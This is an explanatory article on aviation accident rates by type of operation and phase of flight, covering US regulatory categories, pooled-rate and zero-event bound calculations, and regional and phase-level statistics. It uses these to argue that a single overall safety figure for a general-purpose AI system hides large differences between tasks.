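# Aviation accident rates by type of operation and phase of flight, and what they imply for a single AI safety figure

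## How aviation sorts flights and calculates accident rates

Aviation authorities measure safety with accident rates, which are the number of accidents divided by the amount of flying. They calculate separate rates for different types of flying, and the results differ widely. In 2024 nobody died on a US scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. General aviation, which is mostly private, business and training flying, had 300 deaths on board and 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 0.68 for fiscal year 2024.

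### The legal categories

US aviation law is divided into numbered parts, and the industry names types of flying after the part that governs them. Part 121 covers airlines. Part 135 covers smaller commercial operators, with separate categories for scheduled commuter flights and on-demand flights, which include charter, air taxi and air ambulance flights. Part 91 contains the general operating rules, and most private flights operate under it alone. In accident statistics, each of these categories is called a stratum and has its own accident rate.

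A flight's category depends on the combination of seats, payload, engine type, schedule and payment. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, *§ 110.2 Definitions* gives the thresholds, and *Part 119* matches each kind of operation to the part of the rules that covers it.

| Category | What places a flight there | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Part 121 | A published schedule, flown with any jet, or with an aeroplane of more than 9 passenger seats or more than 7,500 pounds of payload; also charters above 30 seats and cargo flights above 7,500 pounds | An airliner from Chicago to Denver |
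| Part 135, commuter | A published schedule with at least five round trips a week on some route, flown with a helicopter or a propeller aeroplane of 9 seats or fewer | A nine-seat propeller service to an island |
| Part 135, on-demand | A paid flight whose time and places the customer negotiates, in an aeroplane of 30 seats or fewer or in a helicopter; also small cargo flights and small scheduled services below five round trips a week | A business jet that a company hires for the day |
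| General aviation | All other civil flying, mostly under Part 91 | An owner flying a four-seater to visit family; a flying lesson |

Some of the boundaries between these categories are odd. A six-seat jet flying a published timetable is classed with the airlines, but a nine-seat propeller aeroplane flying the same timetable is not. An operator with only one route is reclassified from on-demand to commuter when it adds a fifth weekly round trip.

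Some paid flights still count as general aviation. Part 119, which sets the certification rules for commercial operators, generally exempts student instruction, crop dusting, banner towing, firefighting and pipeline patrol, although pilots are usually paid for this work. A few passengers also pay to fly under Part 91. In April 2026 the FAA set up a committee on these passenger flights, including parachute flights and rides in historic aircraft, under its *Part 91 Passenger Carrying ARC Charter* (2026).

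Operations within a category also vary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) that about 1,850 companies and individuals held Part 135 certificates in 2024, with about 11,760 aircraft between them. About 550 of those operators had a single pilot or a single authorised captain. Others ran commuter airlines, jet charters or helicopter ambulances, so the Part 135 rate is an average over very different kinds of work.

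The same aircraft and crew can also change category within a day. On 15 May 2017, two pilots flew a Learjet 35A from Teterboro, New Jersey, to Bedford, Massachusetts, where they collected three passengers and took them to Philadelphia. They then flew back toward Teterboro without passengers, stalled while circling to land, and died in the crash. The NTSB's *Departure From Controlled Flight* (2019) describes the last leg as a positioning flight under Part 91, by an operator that also flew under Part 135. A leg that a customer hires is ordinarily an on-demand flight, but the empty leg after it is general aviation. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the crash under general aviation.

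When the NTSB reviewed 116 fatal and 460 nonfatal Part 135 accidents from 2010 to 2022, it did not count accidents on flights that Part 135 operators had made under Part 91. The review therefore omits the Teterboro crash, even though the board had used its investigation of that crash to argue for stronger safety programmes at Part 135 operators.

The FAA classifies helicopter ambulance flights differently. Under the eCFR's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements*, Part 135 covers medical transport flights with a patient or medical staff on board, as well as the flights to pick up the patient and to return afterwards. The FAA introduced this subpart with its rule on *Helicopter Air Ambulance, Commercial Helicopter, and Part 91 Helicopter Operations* (2014), after a rise in fatal air ambulance accidents. While the proposal was pending, the Flight Safety Foundation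 reported that many flights with medical staff aboard came under less strict rules. A Part 135 accident series that runs through the mid-2010s therefore doesn't cover the same set of flights throughout.

The boundary is now in dispute for public charters, in which one company sells individual seats on a flight that another company operates. A public charter can look exactly like an airline service to a passenger, with a timetable and a ticket, but the definition of a scheduled operation expressly excludes it. A 30-seat regional jet can therefore fly the same route at the same hours under Part 121 as an airline or under Part 135 as an on-demand operator, depending on how the seats are sold. The FAA (2024) objected that some of these services appeared to operate like scheduled airlines under less rigorous rules, and announced that it would rewrite the definitions. That effort has stalled (FlightGlobal,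 *FAA 'public charter' regulatory crackdown stalls under Trump administration*), and the exclusion was still in force in August 2026. The Department of Transportation's *Charter Report* (2026) lists one programme of about 342 flights with a 30-seat Embraer jet and another of about 176.

The NTSB's *US Civil Aviation Accident Statistics* (2026) defines Part 121 as air carrier flying with more than nine passenger seats or, for cargo, more than 7,500 pounds of payload. That summary is fair for most flights but wrong for a 30-seat charter jet, a case the glossary omits.

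The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides aeroplane flying into five groups in its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025). Two cover commercial air transport, one with "complex" aeroplanes (broadly, the larger and jet-powered ones) and one with simpler types. The third is non-commercial flying with complex aeroplanes, which would include a company's own business jet. The fourth is specialised operations, such as crop spraying and aerial photography, and the fifth is non-commercial flying in small aeroplanes. The review covers helicopters, balloons, gliders and drones in separate chapters. US statistics count the company jet, the crop sprayer and the weekend pilot as general aviation, so no single European group corresponds to that category.

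### Accidents, exposure and phase of flight

The numerator of the rate, the number of accidents, also depends on legal definitions. The eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions* defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft receives substantial damage. It must take place between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time all such people have left. An injury is fatal if it causes death within 30 days. Serious injury includes more than 48 hours in hospital, damage to an internal organ, and any broken bone except simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose. Substantial damage must harm the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair. Damage to landing gear, tyres, flaps or wingtips does not qualify, nor does the failure of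 one engine if only that engine is damaged.

A passenger who breaks an ankle in turbulence has therefore been in an accident, even if the aeroplane is undamaged. A landing that wrecks a wheel but hurts nobody is at most an incident, the term for lesser events that affect or could affect safety. An event's class doesn't always reflect how dangerous it was. In an example from EASA, European rules class a very close near-collision in the air as a serious incident, but class a ground vehicle substantially damaging a parked aircraft as an accident, even though the near-collision carried the greater risk. Other bodies' definitions differ from the American one, so comparisons across countries have to allow for that.

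A fatal accident is an accident with at least one fatal injury. The fatal accident rate counts accidents rather than deaths, so a crash that kills one pilot counts the same as one that kills everyone on a full airliner. The NTSB includes suicide, sabotage, theft and terrorism in its accident counts but excludes them from its rates.

The denominator is exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced an accident. Analysts count it in flight hours, departures or miles. The NTSB divides the number of accidents by hours flown and multiplies by 100,000. For 2023 AOPA's *Overall Accident Data*, from the US pilots' association, has 1,097 general aviation accidents, 186 of them fatal, in 28.4 million flight hours:

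1,097 ÷ 28,400,000 × 100,000 = 3.86 accidents per 100,000 hours

186 ÷ 28,400,000 × 100,000 = 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours

The second figure amounts to one fatal accident in about 153,000 hours. Rates for large commercial aeroplanes are often given per million departures instead, and converting between the two requires knowing how long the flights last.

Investigators also assign each accident to a phase of flight, such as takeoff, cruise or landing. An accident is usually a chain of events that runs through several phases, so the NTSB picks one "defining event" and records its phase. At Teterboro the defining event was an aerodynamic stall as the crew turned towards the runway, so it counts as an approach accident, although investigators listed poor planning before takeoff among the contributing causes. The recorded phase is therefore when the flight went irrecoverably wrong,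 and the trouble may have started earlier.

### Two formulas

Anyone who wants one rate for several strata together has to average them. The pooled rate is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the accident rate in stratum i and wᵢ is that stratum's share of total exposure. The formula is only total accidents divided by total exposure, written out stratum by stratum. The shares must use the same unit as the rates: hours with rates per hour, departures with rates per departure.

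Take two invented strata. Airline-like flying has 90% of the hours and 0.1 accidents per 100,000 hours, and private-like flying has 10% of the hours and a rate of 4. Then

R = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.49

In the example, the accident rate for airline-like flying is about one-fifth of the pooled rate of 0.49, and the rate for private-like flying is about eight times the pooled rate, so the pooled rate describes neither kind of flying. R also depends on the use mix, which is the share of activity in each stratum. If private-like flying grows to 20% of the hours, R rises to 0.88 even though neither kind of flying has become riskier.

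The opposite can also happen and is harder to notice. Suppose both strata get worse, to 0.12 and 4.4, while private-like flying shrinks to 5% of the hours. The pooled rate falls to 0.33, and someone who saw only that number would conclude that safety had improved.

The other formula deals with records that contain no accidents at all. Zero events in a year do not establish a risk of zero, and the useful question is how large the risk could be and still leave a clean record. Suppose each of N independent trials has the same probability p of an event. The chance of no event in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of none in all N is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

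(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 trials without an event, the bound is 0.3%. A higher true probability is possible, but it would produce 1,000 trials without an event less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good for large N and slightly too high for small N. After 20 trials without an event, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

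The formula requires many trials when events are rare. If each flight hour counts as a trial, an operator would need 3 ÷ 0.0000065, or about 460,000, hours without a fatal accident to show from a clean record alone that its fatal accident rate was below general aviation's 0.65 per 100,000 hours.

The bound depends on both assumptions in the derivation. If the trials are near-copies of one another, a thousand of them hold much less information than a thousand independent trials would. If they come from different strata, the bound applies to that particular mixture. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clean trials were easy cases and 100 were hard ones. The bound for the mixture is 0.3%, but the bound for the hard cases alone is 3/100, or 3%, and this is the one that applies to a user who brings only hard cases.

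### Operating envelopes

An accident rate is informative about a new flight only if that flight resembles the ones used to calculate the rate. A system's operating envelope is the stated set of conditions, users and tasks that it is meant for and that its safety figure covers. Engineers who work on automated driving call the formal written version an operational design domain.

Commercial aviation puts much of its operating limits in writing. Under Part 119, every certificate holder must have operations specifications, which list the authorisations and limitations for each kind of operation it conducts. An airline or charter company may fly only in the geographical areas its specifications authorise, and applicants for certain new kinds of operation must first carry out proving tests. A charter company therefore needs new authority to start a scheduled jet service, however good its charter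 record.

A general-purpose AI system has no document of that sort. It is a system, such as a chatbot or an agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), that a company offers for many tasks rather than one stated use. The same system may polish a letter for one person, answer another's question about a drug dose and change a bank's software. People still want one safety figure for it. A buyer wants to compare two products, a developer wants to know whether the new version is safer than the old one, and a regulator may want a threshold that a system must meet before release. One number is also easy to publish and remember. But any overall failure rate for such a system is a pooled rate, and its weights depend on which tasks the testers chose or the users brought.

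## Accident records by type of operation

### The four US categories

The table below compares the four US categories in 2014 and adds general aviation's figures for 2023. The 2014 counts are NTSB figures reported in ISHN's *Aviation accidents on the rise* and Flying's *GA Fatal Crashes Up Slightly in 2014*. The Part 135 hours and fatal accidents are from the Flight Safety Foundation.

| Category | Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Hours flown (millions) | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
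|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 121 airlines | 2014 | 28 | 0 | about 18 | about 0.16 | 0 |
| Part 135 commuter | 2014 | 4 | 0 | about 0.35 | about 1.1 | 0 |
| Part 135 on-demand | 2014 | 35 | 8 | 3.45 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| General aviation | 2014 | 1,221 | 253 | 18.1 | 6.74 | 1.40 |
| General aviation | 2023 | 1,097 | 186 | 28.4 | 3.86 | 0.65 |

Some of the hours are estimates. Commuter hours are the Part 135 total, nearly 3.8 million, minus on-demand hours. General aviation's 2014 hours are its accident count divided by its accident rate. Airline hours, roughly 18 million a year, are the number of flights multiplied by their average length. Rates published by the International Air Transport Association (IATA) imply about 9.4 million North American airline flights in 2024, and rates in Darby (2012), *Absolute Zero*, imply that the average scheduled US airline flight lasted about 1.9 hours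 in 2011. Applying the 18 million hours to 2014 gives an accident rate close to the 0.162 per 100,000 hours that Darby reported for scheduled airline flights in 2011.

For the commercial categories, 2014 was a fairly ordinary year. The Part 135 accidents that the NTSB reviewed for 2010 to 2022 averaged 44 a year, 9 of them fatal, compared with 39 in 2014, 8 of them fatal. Airlines averaged about 30 accidents a year from 2009 to 2018, according to NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats*, which also revises the 2014 airline count from 28 to 31. General aviation has changed much more, so it has a second row. NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* gives annual figures for all categories through 2024.

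A ratio of fatal accident rates requires a nonzero airline rate, so the ratios below use a longer-run figure. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives the airline rate since 2001 as 0.006 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or one in 16.3 million hours.

| Comparison | All accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand against airlines | 6 to 7 times | about 40 times |
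| General aviation against on-demand, 2014 | 6 to 7 times | 6 times |
| General aviation against airlines, 2014 | about 40 times | about 230 times |
| General aviation against airlines, with 2023 general aviation rates | about 25 times | about 110 times |

General aviation's accident rate is roughly ten times the airlines', and its fatal accident rate is roughly a hundred times theirs. On-demand flying has more than ten times the airlines' fatal accident rate but only a few times their overall accident rate. General aviation's rates are a few times those of on-demand flying on both measures, though the gap may have narrowed. General aviation's fatal rate of 0.65 in 2023 was between two and three times the on-demand rates of 0.30 in 2013 and 0.23 in 2014 in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data*. However, these figures come from different years, and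 the on-demand fatal accident rate in 2019 was the highest since 2008, according to AVweb's *Accidents Edge Up in 2019*.

Commuter flying is harder to compare with scheduled airlines because the gap depends on whether accidents are measured per hour or per departure. Its accident rate in 2011 was 1.303 per 100,000 hours, eight times the rate for scheduled airlines, but Darby found that it was only 2.3 times as high per departure.

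The ratios for fatal accidents are larger because airline accidents are usually mild. Of the 295 airline accidents from 2009 to 2018, 160 involved a serious injury but no substantial aircraft damage, and 123 involved substantial damage but no serious injuries. Only 12 fell into the top two of the NTSB's four severity classes, which include every fatal accident. In general aviation, 21% of accidents in 2014 and 17% in 2023 were fatal. Comparing all accidents therefore understates the difference in the risk of dying.

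General aviation's accident rate fell by 43% between 2014 and 2023, but the number of accidents fell by only 10%. Most of the fall in the rate came from a rise in estimated flight hours, from 18.1 million to 28.4 million. With the 2014 hours, the 2023 accidents would have given a rate of 6.1 instead of 3.86. Part of the rise in hours may come from differences in what the two estimates cover and how surveyors made them, rather than from more flying.

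The fatal rate has continued to fall since. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety* (2025) gives 0.83 for fiscal year 2017, a peak of 0.95 in 2019 and an estimated 0.68 in 2024, the lowest since the agency began tracking it in 2009. In August 2025, *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025), from the FAA and industry committee GAJSC, put the rate so far in fiscal 2025 at 0.60. The decline was uneven, with the rate dropping to 0.75 in 2021 and returning to 0.90 a year later.

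### Inside general aviation

General aviation includes flying for very different purposes. The NTSB counted the aircraft involved in general aviation accidents in 2018 by the purpose of the flight:

| Purpose of flight | Aircraft in accidents, 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 852 | 66% |
| Instructional | 202 | 16% |
| Agricultural (aerial application) | 50 | 4% |
| Business, including corporate flights with professional crews | 39 | 3% |
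| All other and unknown | 149 | 12% |

These counts do not show which purpose is the most dangerous. Personal flights could lead the list because they are risky or because there are many of them. Deciding between those explanations requires the number of hours flown for each purpose. The FAA collects these figures in a voluntary annual survey of aircraft owners (General Aviation News, 2026).

Agricultural pilots had 5.69 accidents and 1.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, the trade body for crop-spraying pilots (*FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released with Hours Flown by Ag*, 2026). The association divided the year's 54 accidents, 13 of them fatal, by the 949,149 hours in the FAA's survey. The fatal rate is about twice the FAA's estimate for general aviation as a whole in the same fiscal year.

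In the longer agricultural record, the overall accident rate fell by 28%, from an average of 9.64 in 1993 to 1998 to 6.95 in 1999 to 2024. The association links the improvement to a training programme that began between the two periods. The fatal accident rate fell by only 3%, so the improvement was mostly in non-fatal accidents. A safety figure based on all accidents would therefore show a large improvement even though the risk of death barely changed.

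The available rates for business flying are per aircraft rather than per hour flown. *Business Aviation Safety Review 2024*, from the aviation data company Cirium, counts eight fatal accidents worldwide for business jets in 2024, or about 0.04 per 100 aircraft. It counts twelve for business turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, or about 0.11 per 100 aircraft. Turboprops in the US survey flew an average of about 240 hours each in 2024. If business turboprops worldwide fly about as much, their rate is roughly 0.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, somewhat below the general aviation average.

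Fractional ownership operations, one part of business aviation, have very few accidents. Several customers each own a share of an aircraft, and a management company flies it for them under subpart K of Part 91. AIN's *2024 business jet fatalities drop nearly 35* (2025) counted 16 occurrences involving US fractional jets in the NTSB database over 18 years. One was a brake fire on a taxiing Challenger 650 whose captain had been riding the brakes to burn off excess fuel. The count cannot be converted to a rate without flight hours. Accident statistics place these flights in the same category as flights by student pilots and home-built aircraft.

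Amateur-built aircraft are constructed largely by their owners. The FAA says that experimental and amateur-built aircraft, along with helicopters, improved most in 2024, but its fact sheet gives no separate rate for them.

On the available figures, general aviation helicopters and aeroplanes had almost the same accident rates in 2023. Helicopters had 109 accidents, 18 of them fatal, according to State Aviation Journal's *AOPA's Air Safety Institute Releases 35th Richard G. McSpadden Report*. The FAA survey gives 2.91 million helicopter hours for that year, which makes about 3.7 accidents and 0.62 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Aeroplanes had the other 988 accidents, 168 of them fatal, and the remaining 25.5 million hours, which makes 3.9 and 0.66. The survey also covers Part 135 flying, so the helicopter rate would be higher if the accident counts leave some of that out. The fatal rate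 for crop spraying, by contrast, is double the average. Separate rates are useful only where risk really differs, so dividing general aviation by the job the pilot is doing seems more informative here than dividing it into aeroplanes and helicopters.

Published rates for Part 135 separate commuter from on-demand flying, and the NTSB also divides on-demand flying into aeroplanes and helicopters. In its review of Part 135, the NTSB wanted rates by type of certificate and scope of operation, from single-pilot businesses upward, but found that neither its accident database nor the FAA's activity data could fully support them. It asked the FAA to develop a single, unbiased method of estimating activity for every certificate holder. Until those rates exist, customers have to rely on the same average whether they charter a large operator's jet or hire a single pilot with one small aeroplane.

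### A pooled rate for all US civil flying

The pooled-rate formula combines the four 2014 rows, which have 39.9 million hours between them:

R = (0.451 × 0.16) + (0.009 × 1.1) + (0.086 × 1.01) + (0.454 × 6.74) ≈ 3.23 accidents per 100,000 hours

The pooled fatal accident rate, from 261 fatal accidents, is 0.65.

If general aviation pilots had flown half as much at the same risk per hour, they would have flown about 9.1 million hours and had about 611 accidents. The hours and accidents for other types of operation would be unchanged.

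| | As flown in 2014 | With half the general aviation hours |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours (millions) | 39.9 | 30.8 |
| Accidents | 1,288 | about 678 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 3.23 | 2.20 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The headline rate improves by about a third. There are fewer accidents, which is a real benefit, but only because some people have stopped flying. Pilots who still fly face the same risk per hour as before.

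The pooled rate changes little with the estimate of airline hours. It would be 3.31 with 17 million hours instead of 18 million, and 3.07 with 20 million.

A pooled rate can also hide a deterioration in one type of operation. If the airlines had had 56 accidents in 2014 instead of 28, their own rate would have doubled, but the pooled rate would have risen only from 3.23 to 3.30, a 2% change that would look like ordinary variation. General aviation had 95% of the accidents that year and flew 45% of the hours, so the pooled rate mostly reflects general aviation. In 2018, general aviation again had most of the accidents, with 1,275 of 1,347, including 224 of the 231 fatal ones.

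The pooled figure is most misleading for airline passengers, because it is about twenty times the airline accident rate. For private pilots, it is about half the actual rate.

### Differences among airlines

The airline accident rate is also an average, because Part 121 covers charter and other nonscheduled flights as well as scheduled ones. *Safety Improves in U.S. On-Demand Operations* (Darby, 2010) reports 0.26 accidents per 100,000 departures for scheduled flights in 2009 and 2.66 for nonscheduled flights, about ten times as high. In 2008 the rates were 0.19 and 4.83, a ratio of 25. The nonscheduled rate for 2009 seems to rest on only about four accidents, so its exact size means little, but the gap was large in both years.

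Worldwide figures show wider differences. IATA, whose members carry about 85% of global air traffic, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Its rates use flights as the denominator. They cover commercial aircraft of at least 5,700 kilograms, with executive jets and piston aircraft left out, so they are not comparable with the US rates per 100,000 hours. The number of accidents stands in brackets after each rate:

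| Region where the airline is registered | All aircraft, 2024 | All aircraft, 2025 | Jets, 2025 | Turboprops, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12.13 (11) | 7.86 (7) | 3.59 (2) | 14.96 (5) |
| Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) | 1.44 (2) | 2.74 (4) | 0 (0) | 64.86 (4) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.84 (5) | 1.77 (5) | 0.81 (2) | 8.77 (3) |
| North America | 1.49 (14) | 1.68 (16) | 1.78 (16) | 0 (0) |
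| Europe | 1.48 (12) | 1.30 (11) | 1.04 (8) | 3.69 (3) |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.08 (7) | 0.91 (6) | 1.07 (6) | 0 (0) |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.09 (2) | 0.53 (1) | 0.54 (1) | 0 (0) |
| North Asia | 0.16 (1) | 0.16 (1) | 0.16 (1) | 0 (0) |
| World | 1.42 (54) | 1.32 (51) | 1.03 (36) | 4.08 (15) |

Turboprops had four times the accident rate of jets. The rate for African airlines, 7.86, was about 50 times the 0.16 for airlines in North Asia. That ratio could rest on a single accident in North Asia, but the five-year averages of 9.37 and 0.18 give nearly the same one. The gap between the safest and least safe regions is therefore larger than the gap in all accidents between US general aviation and US airlines, even though the regional figures cover only commercial flights on fairly large aircraft.

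Part of Africa's high rate comes from its use mix. The counts and rates imply that turboprops made about 37% of African flights in 2025, against less than 10% worldwide. If African airlines had kept their own accident rates for each type of aircraft but flown the world's mix of jets and turboprops, their overall rate would have been:

(0.905 × 3.59) + (0.095 × 14.96) ≈ 4.7 per million

This adjustment, which statisticians call standardisation, removes about 40% of the African rate, but the remainder is still more than three times the world average. The fleet therefore explains much of the gap, but not most of it. The exact share is uncertain because the calculation includes only seven accidents.

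Accident rates also vary with the age of an aircraft's design. Airbus' statistics page, *Fatal Accidents*, sorts jets into generations by their technology. The newest generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's rate.

The world accident rate varies by source. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reports 85 accidents and a rate of 2.2 per million departures for the same year. IATA (2025) first put the 2024 rate at 1.13 per million flights, based on 40.6 million flights. A year later, after revising its accident criteria and flight totals, IATA put the 2024 rate at 1.42, based on 37.9 million flights. On the revised figures, the rate fell from 1.42 in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, though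 a reader who compared the two press releases without reading the notes would see a rise from 1.13 to 1.32.

### Small strata

Splitting the data by type of operation gives each user a more relevant rate but bases each rate on fewer accidents. If accidents happen independently, a yearly count that averages n will usually vary by about √n through chance alone. A category that averages 200 fatal accidents a year will vary by about 14, or 7%, while one that averages four will vary by about two, or 50%.

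The accident rate for turboprop airlines in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025, the highest figure in IATA's table. Four accidents, one of which killed 48 people, account for the whole increase. Four accidents at that rate imply only about 62,000 flights in the year, so each accident adds about 16 per million to the rate.

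These two results do not establish that the risk changed. With 62,000 flights, the 3/N bound for a year without accidents is about 48 per million, so the clean record in 2024 was compatible with a very high risk. The 95% confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from about 18 to 166 per million, which overlaps the 2024 range. The five-year average is 24 per million, or about 1.5 accidents a year. If the risk stayed constant at that level, the chance of a year with no accidents would be about 23%, and of a year with four or more, about 6%. The risk may have increased, but bad luck is also a reasonable explanation.

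Other cells in the table are just as unstable. In 2024, African jets had a higher rate than African turboprops, at 13.10 against 10.74. In 2025 the jets were at 3.59 and the turboprops at 14.96, so which type looks safer depends on the year. The rate for North American turboprops fell from 7.97, based on four accidents, to zero.

The same problem affects the rate for agricultural flying. The NAAA reports 13 fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025. If pilots flew as many hours in 2025 as in 2024, the fatal accident rate fell from 1.37 to about 0.42 per 100,000 hours. That would take it from twice the general aviation average to below the average in a year. If the true risk was the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as 13 and 4 would happen about one time in twenty. That is unusual enough to investigate, but anyone who checks dozens of small categories will find several such swings.

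US commuter operators had no fatal accidents in 2012, for the sixth year in a row (Claims Journal, 2013). They flew about 0.35 million hours a year, or 2.1 million over the six years, which gives a 3/N upper bound of 0.14 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. This is below the on-demand rates of 0.23 and 0.30, so the record supports the view that commuter flights were safer than on-demand flights. It could not show that they were as safe as the airlines, because the bound is more than twenty times the airline rate. A commuter flight had a fatal crash at Togiak, Alaska, in 2016, and by 2019 the commuter accident rate was among the worst in two decades.

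The scheduled US airlines have far more exposure, but one year is still a short record for an event this rare. Nobody died on them in 2024. North American airlines as a whole made about 9.4 million flights that year and had a fatality risk of zero in IATA's figures. The bound is

3 ÷ 9,400,000 ≈ 0.32 fatal accidents per million flights

or one in about 3.1 million flights. The world's airlines averaged one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, a rate of 0.18 per million. On the evidence of 2024 alone, then, North American airlines could have been worse than the world average. Their longer record is what shows otherwise. Even at the long-run US rate of one fatal accident in 16.3 million hours, an industry that flies 18 million hours a year would have a year without a fatal accident about one time in three.

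On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 64 people on the airliner. The collision exposed serious hazards around the airport. IATA put the 2025 fatality risk for North American airlines at 0.21 per million flights, equivalent to about two accidents without survivors. Even with the collision, this was below 0.32 per million, the highest risk consistent with the 2024 record.

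### Deaths by type of operation in Europe

Aviation deaths in Europe are split among types of operation much as they are in the United States. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counted 91 deaths in accidents involving EU-registered aircraft in 2024, down from 121 the year before. According to Ryan (2025), in *EU Air Accident Fatalities Declined in 2024*, non-commercial flying accounted for 91.2% of them (83 people), specialised operations such as crop spraying for 5.5% (5 people), and commercial air transport for 3.3% (3 people).

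In US statistics, the first two groups would both count as general aviation, with a combined share of 96.7%. The National Safety Council reports nearly the same share for the US in 2024, when 300 of the 316 deaths on board civil aircraft, or 95%, were in general aviation.

Like Eurostat, EASA recorded three deaths in European commercial air transport in 2024. They occurred in three separate accidents, in a year with more than 7.7 million flights. EASA's other totals differ from Eurostat's. It counted 14 helicopter deaths to Eurostat's 6, and 12 sailplane deaths to Eurostat's 10. In both sources, private flying accounts for most of the deaths.

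A category's share of deaths doesn't measure its accident rate, because the share also depends on how much people fly in each category. The share is also less stable than a count of accidents, because one airliner carries so many people. The world's airlines had seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, and two crashes accounted for 77% of the 2025 total. One more accident in Europe in 2024 with as many airline deaths as the Washington collision would have raised the commercial share of Europe's aviation deaths from 3.3% to 43%.

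## Accident records by phase of flight

Risk also varies within a single flight, and on large jets most fatal accidents happen during the short time spent close to the runway. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) sorts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 by phase. The accidents involved Western-built commercial jets weighing more than 60,000 pounds and killed 1,115 people on board. Boeing also estimates how much of a 1.5-hour flight each phase takes, so risk per minute can be compared across phases.

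### Risk per minute on large jets

| Phase | Fatal accidents | Share of fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Share of deaths on board | Share of flight time | Relative risk per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, loading, parked or under tow | 2 | 6% | 0 | 0% | none given | |
| Takeoff | 5 | 16% | 177 | 16% | 1% | 16 |
| Initial climb | 2 | 6% | 17 | 2% | 1% | 6 |
| Climb with flaps up | 3 | 10% | 347 | 31% | 14% | 0.7 |
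| Cruise | 3 | 10% | 68 | 6% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Descent | 1 | 3% | 71 | 6% | 11% | 0.3 |
| Initial approach | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 12% | 0 |
| Final approach | 4 | 13% | 165 | 15% | 3% | 4 |
| Landing | 11 | 35% | 270 | 24% | 1% | 35 |

The last column divides each phase's share of fatal accidents by its share of flight time, so a phase of average risk would score 1. For landing and cruise the sums are

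35% ÷ 1% = 35

10% ÷ 57% ≈ 0.175

35 ÷ 0.175 = 200

A minute of landing therefore carried about 200 times the fatal accident risk of a minute of cruise.

That ratio is approximate, partly because Boeing rounds the time shares to whole percentages. A landing share reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or about 27 to 81 seconds of a 90-minute flight, which would put the ratio anywhere from 400 down to 130. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding because there were only eleven fatal accidents in landing and three in cruise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 55 to nearly 1,200.

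Boeing's 1.5-hour model flight is also shorter than the average flight. Jets in Boeing's fleet count flew 78.3 million hours on 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. If the extra time is all cruise, the average flight has twice as much cruise as the model flight, and the ratio rises to about 400. With any of these corrections, landing still has a far higher accident rate per minute than cruise.

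Landing takes so little time because it is defined narrowly. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, it begins at the flare, when the aircraft is just above the runway and the pilot raises its nose, and ends when the aircraft leaves the runway. Takeoff ends when the aircraft reaches 35 feet or the crew raises the landing gear, whichever comes first. Airbus also combines climb, cruise and descent, which Boeing separates, into one en-route phase. By Boeing's figures, that phase would account for 82% of flight time and 7 of the 31 fatal accidents.

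Airbus also finds that most accidents of the past 20 years happened during approach and landing. *Accidents by Flight Phase*, published by Airbus, attributes this mainly to workload. Crews have to navigate precisely, change the aircraft's configuration and talk to air traffic control, often in crowded airspace or bad weather. They are also close to the ground, so they have little time to correct a mistake.

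### Accidents and deaths give different rankings

Climb had only three fatal accidents, the same number as cruise, but 31% of the deaths on board, more than any other phase. All but one of those 347 deaths came from two crashes of Boeing 737 MAXs, Lion Air 610 in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019. In both, a flight-control program, which worked only with the flaps retracted, responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The death toll in climb is therefore due more to a defect in one model than to any general hazard of climbing.

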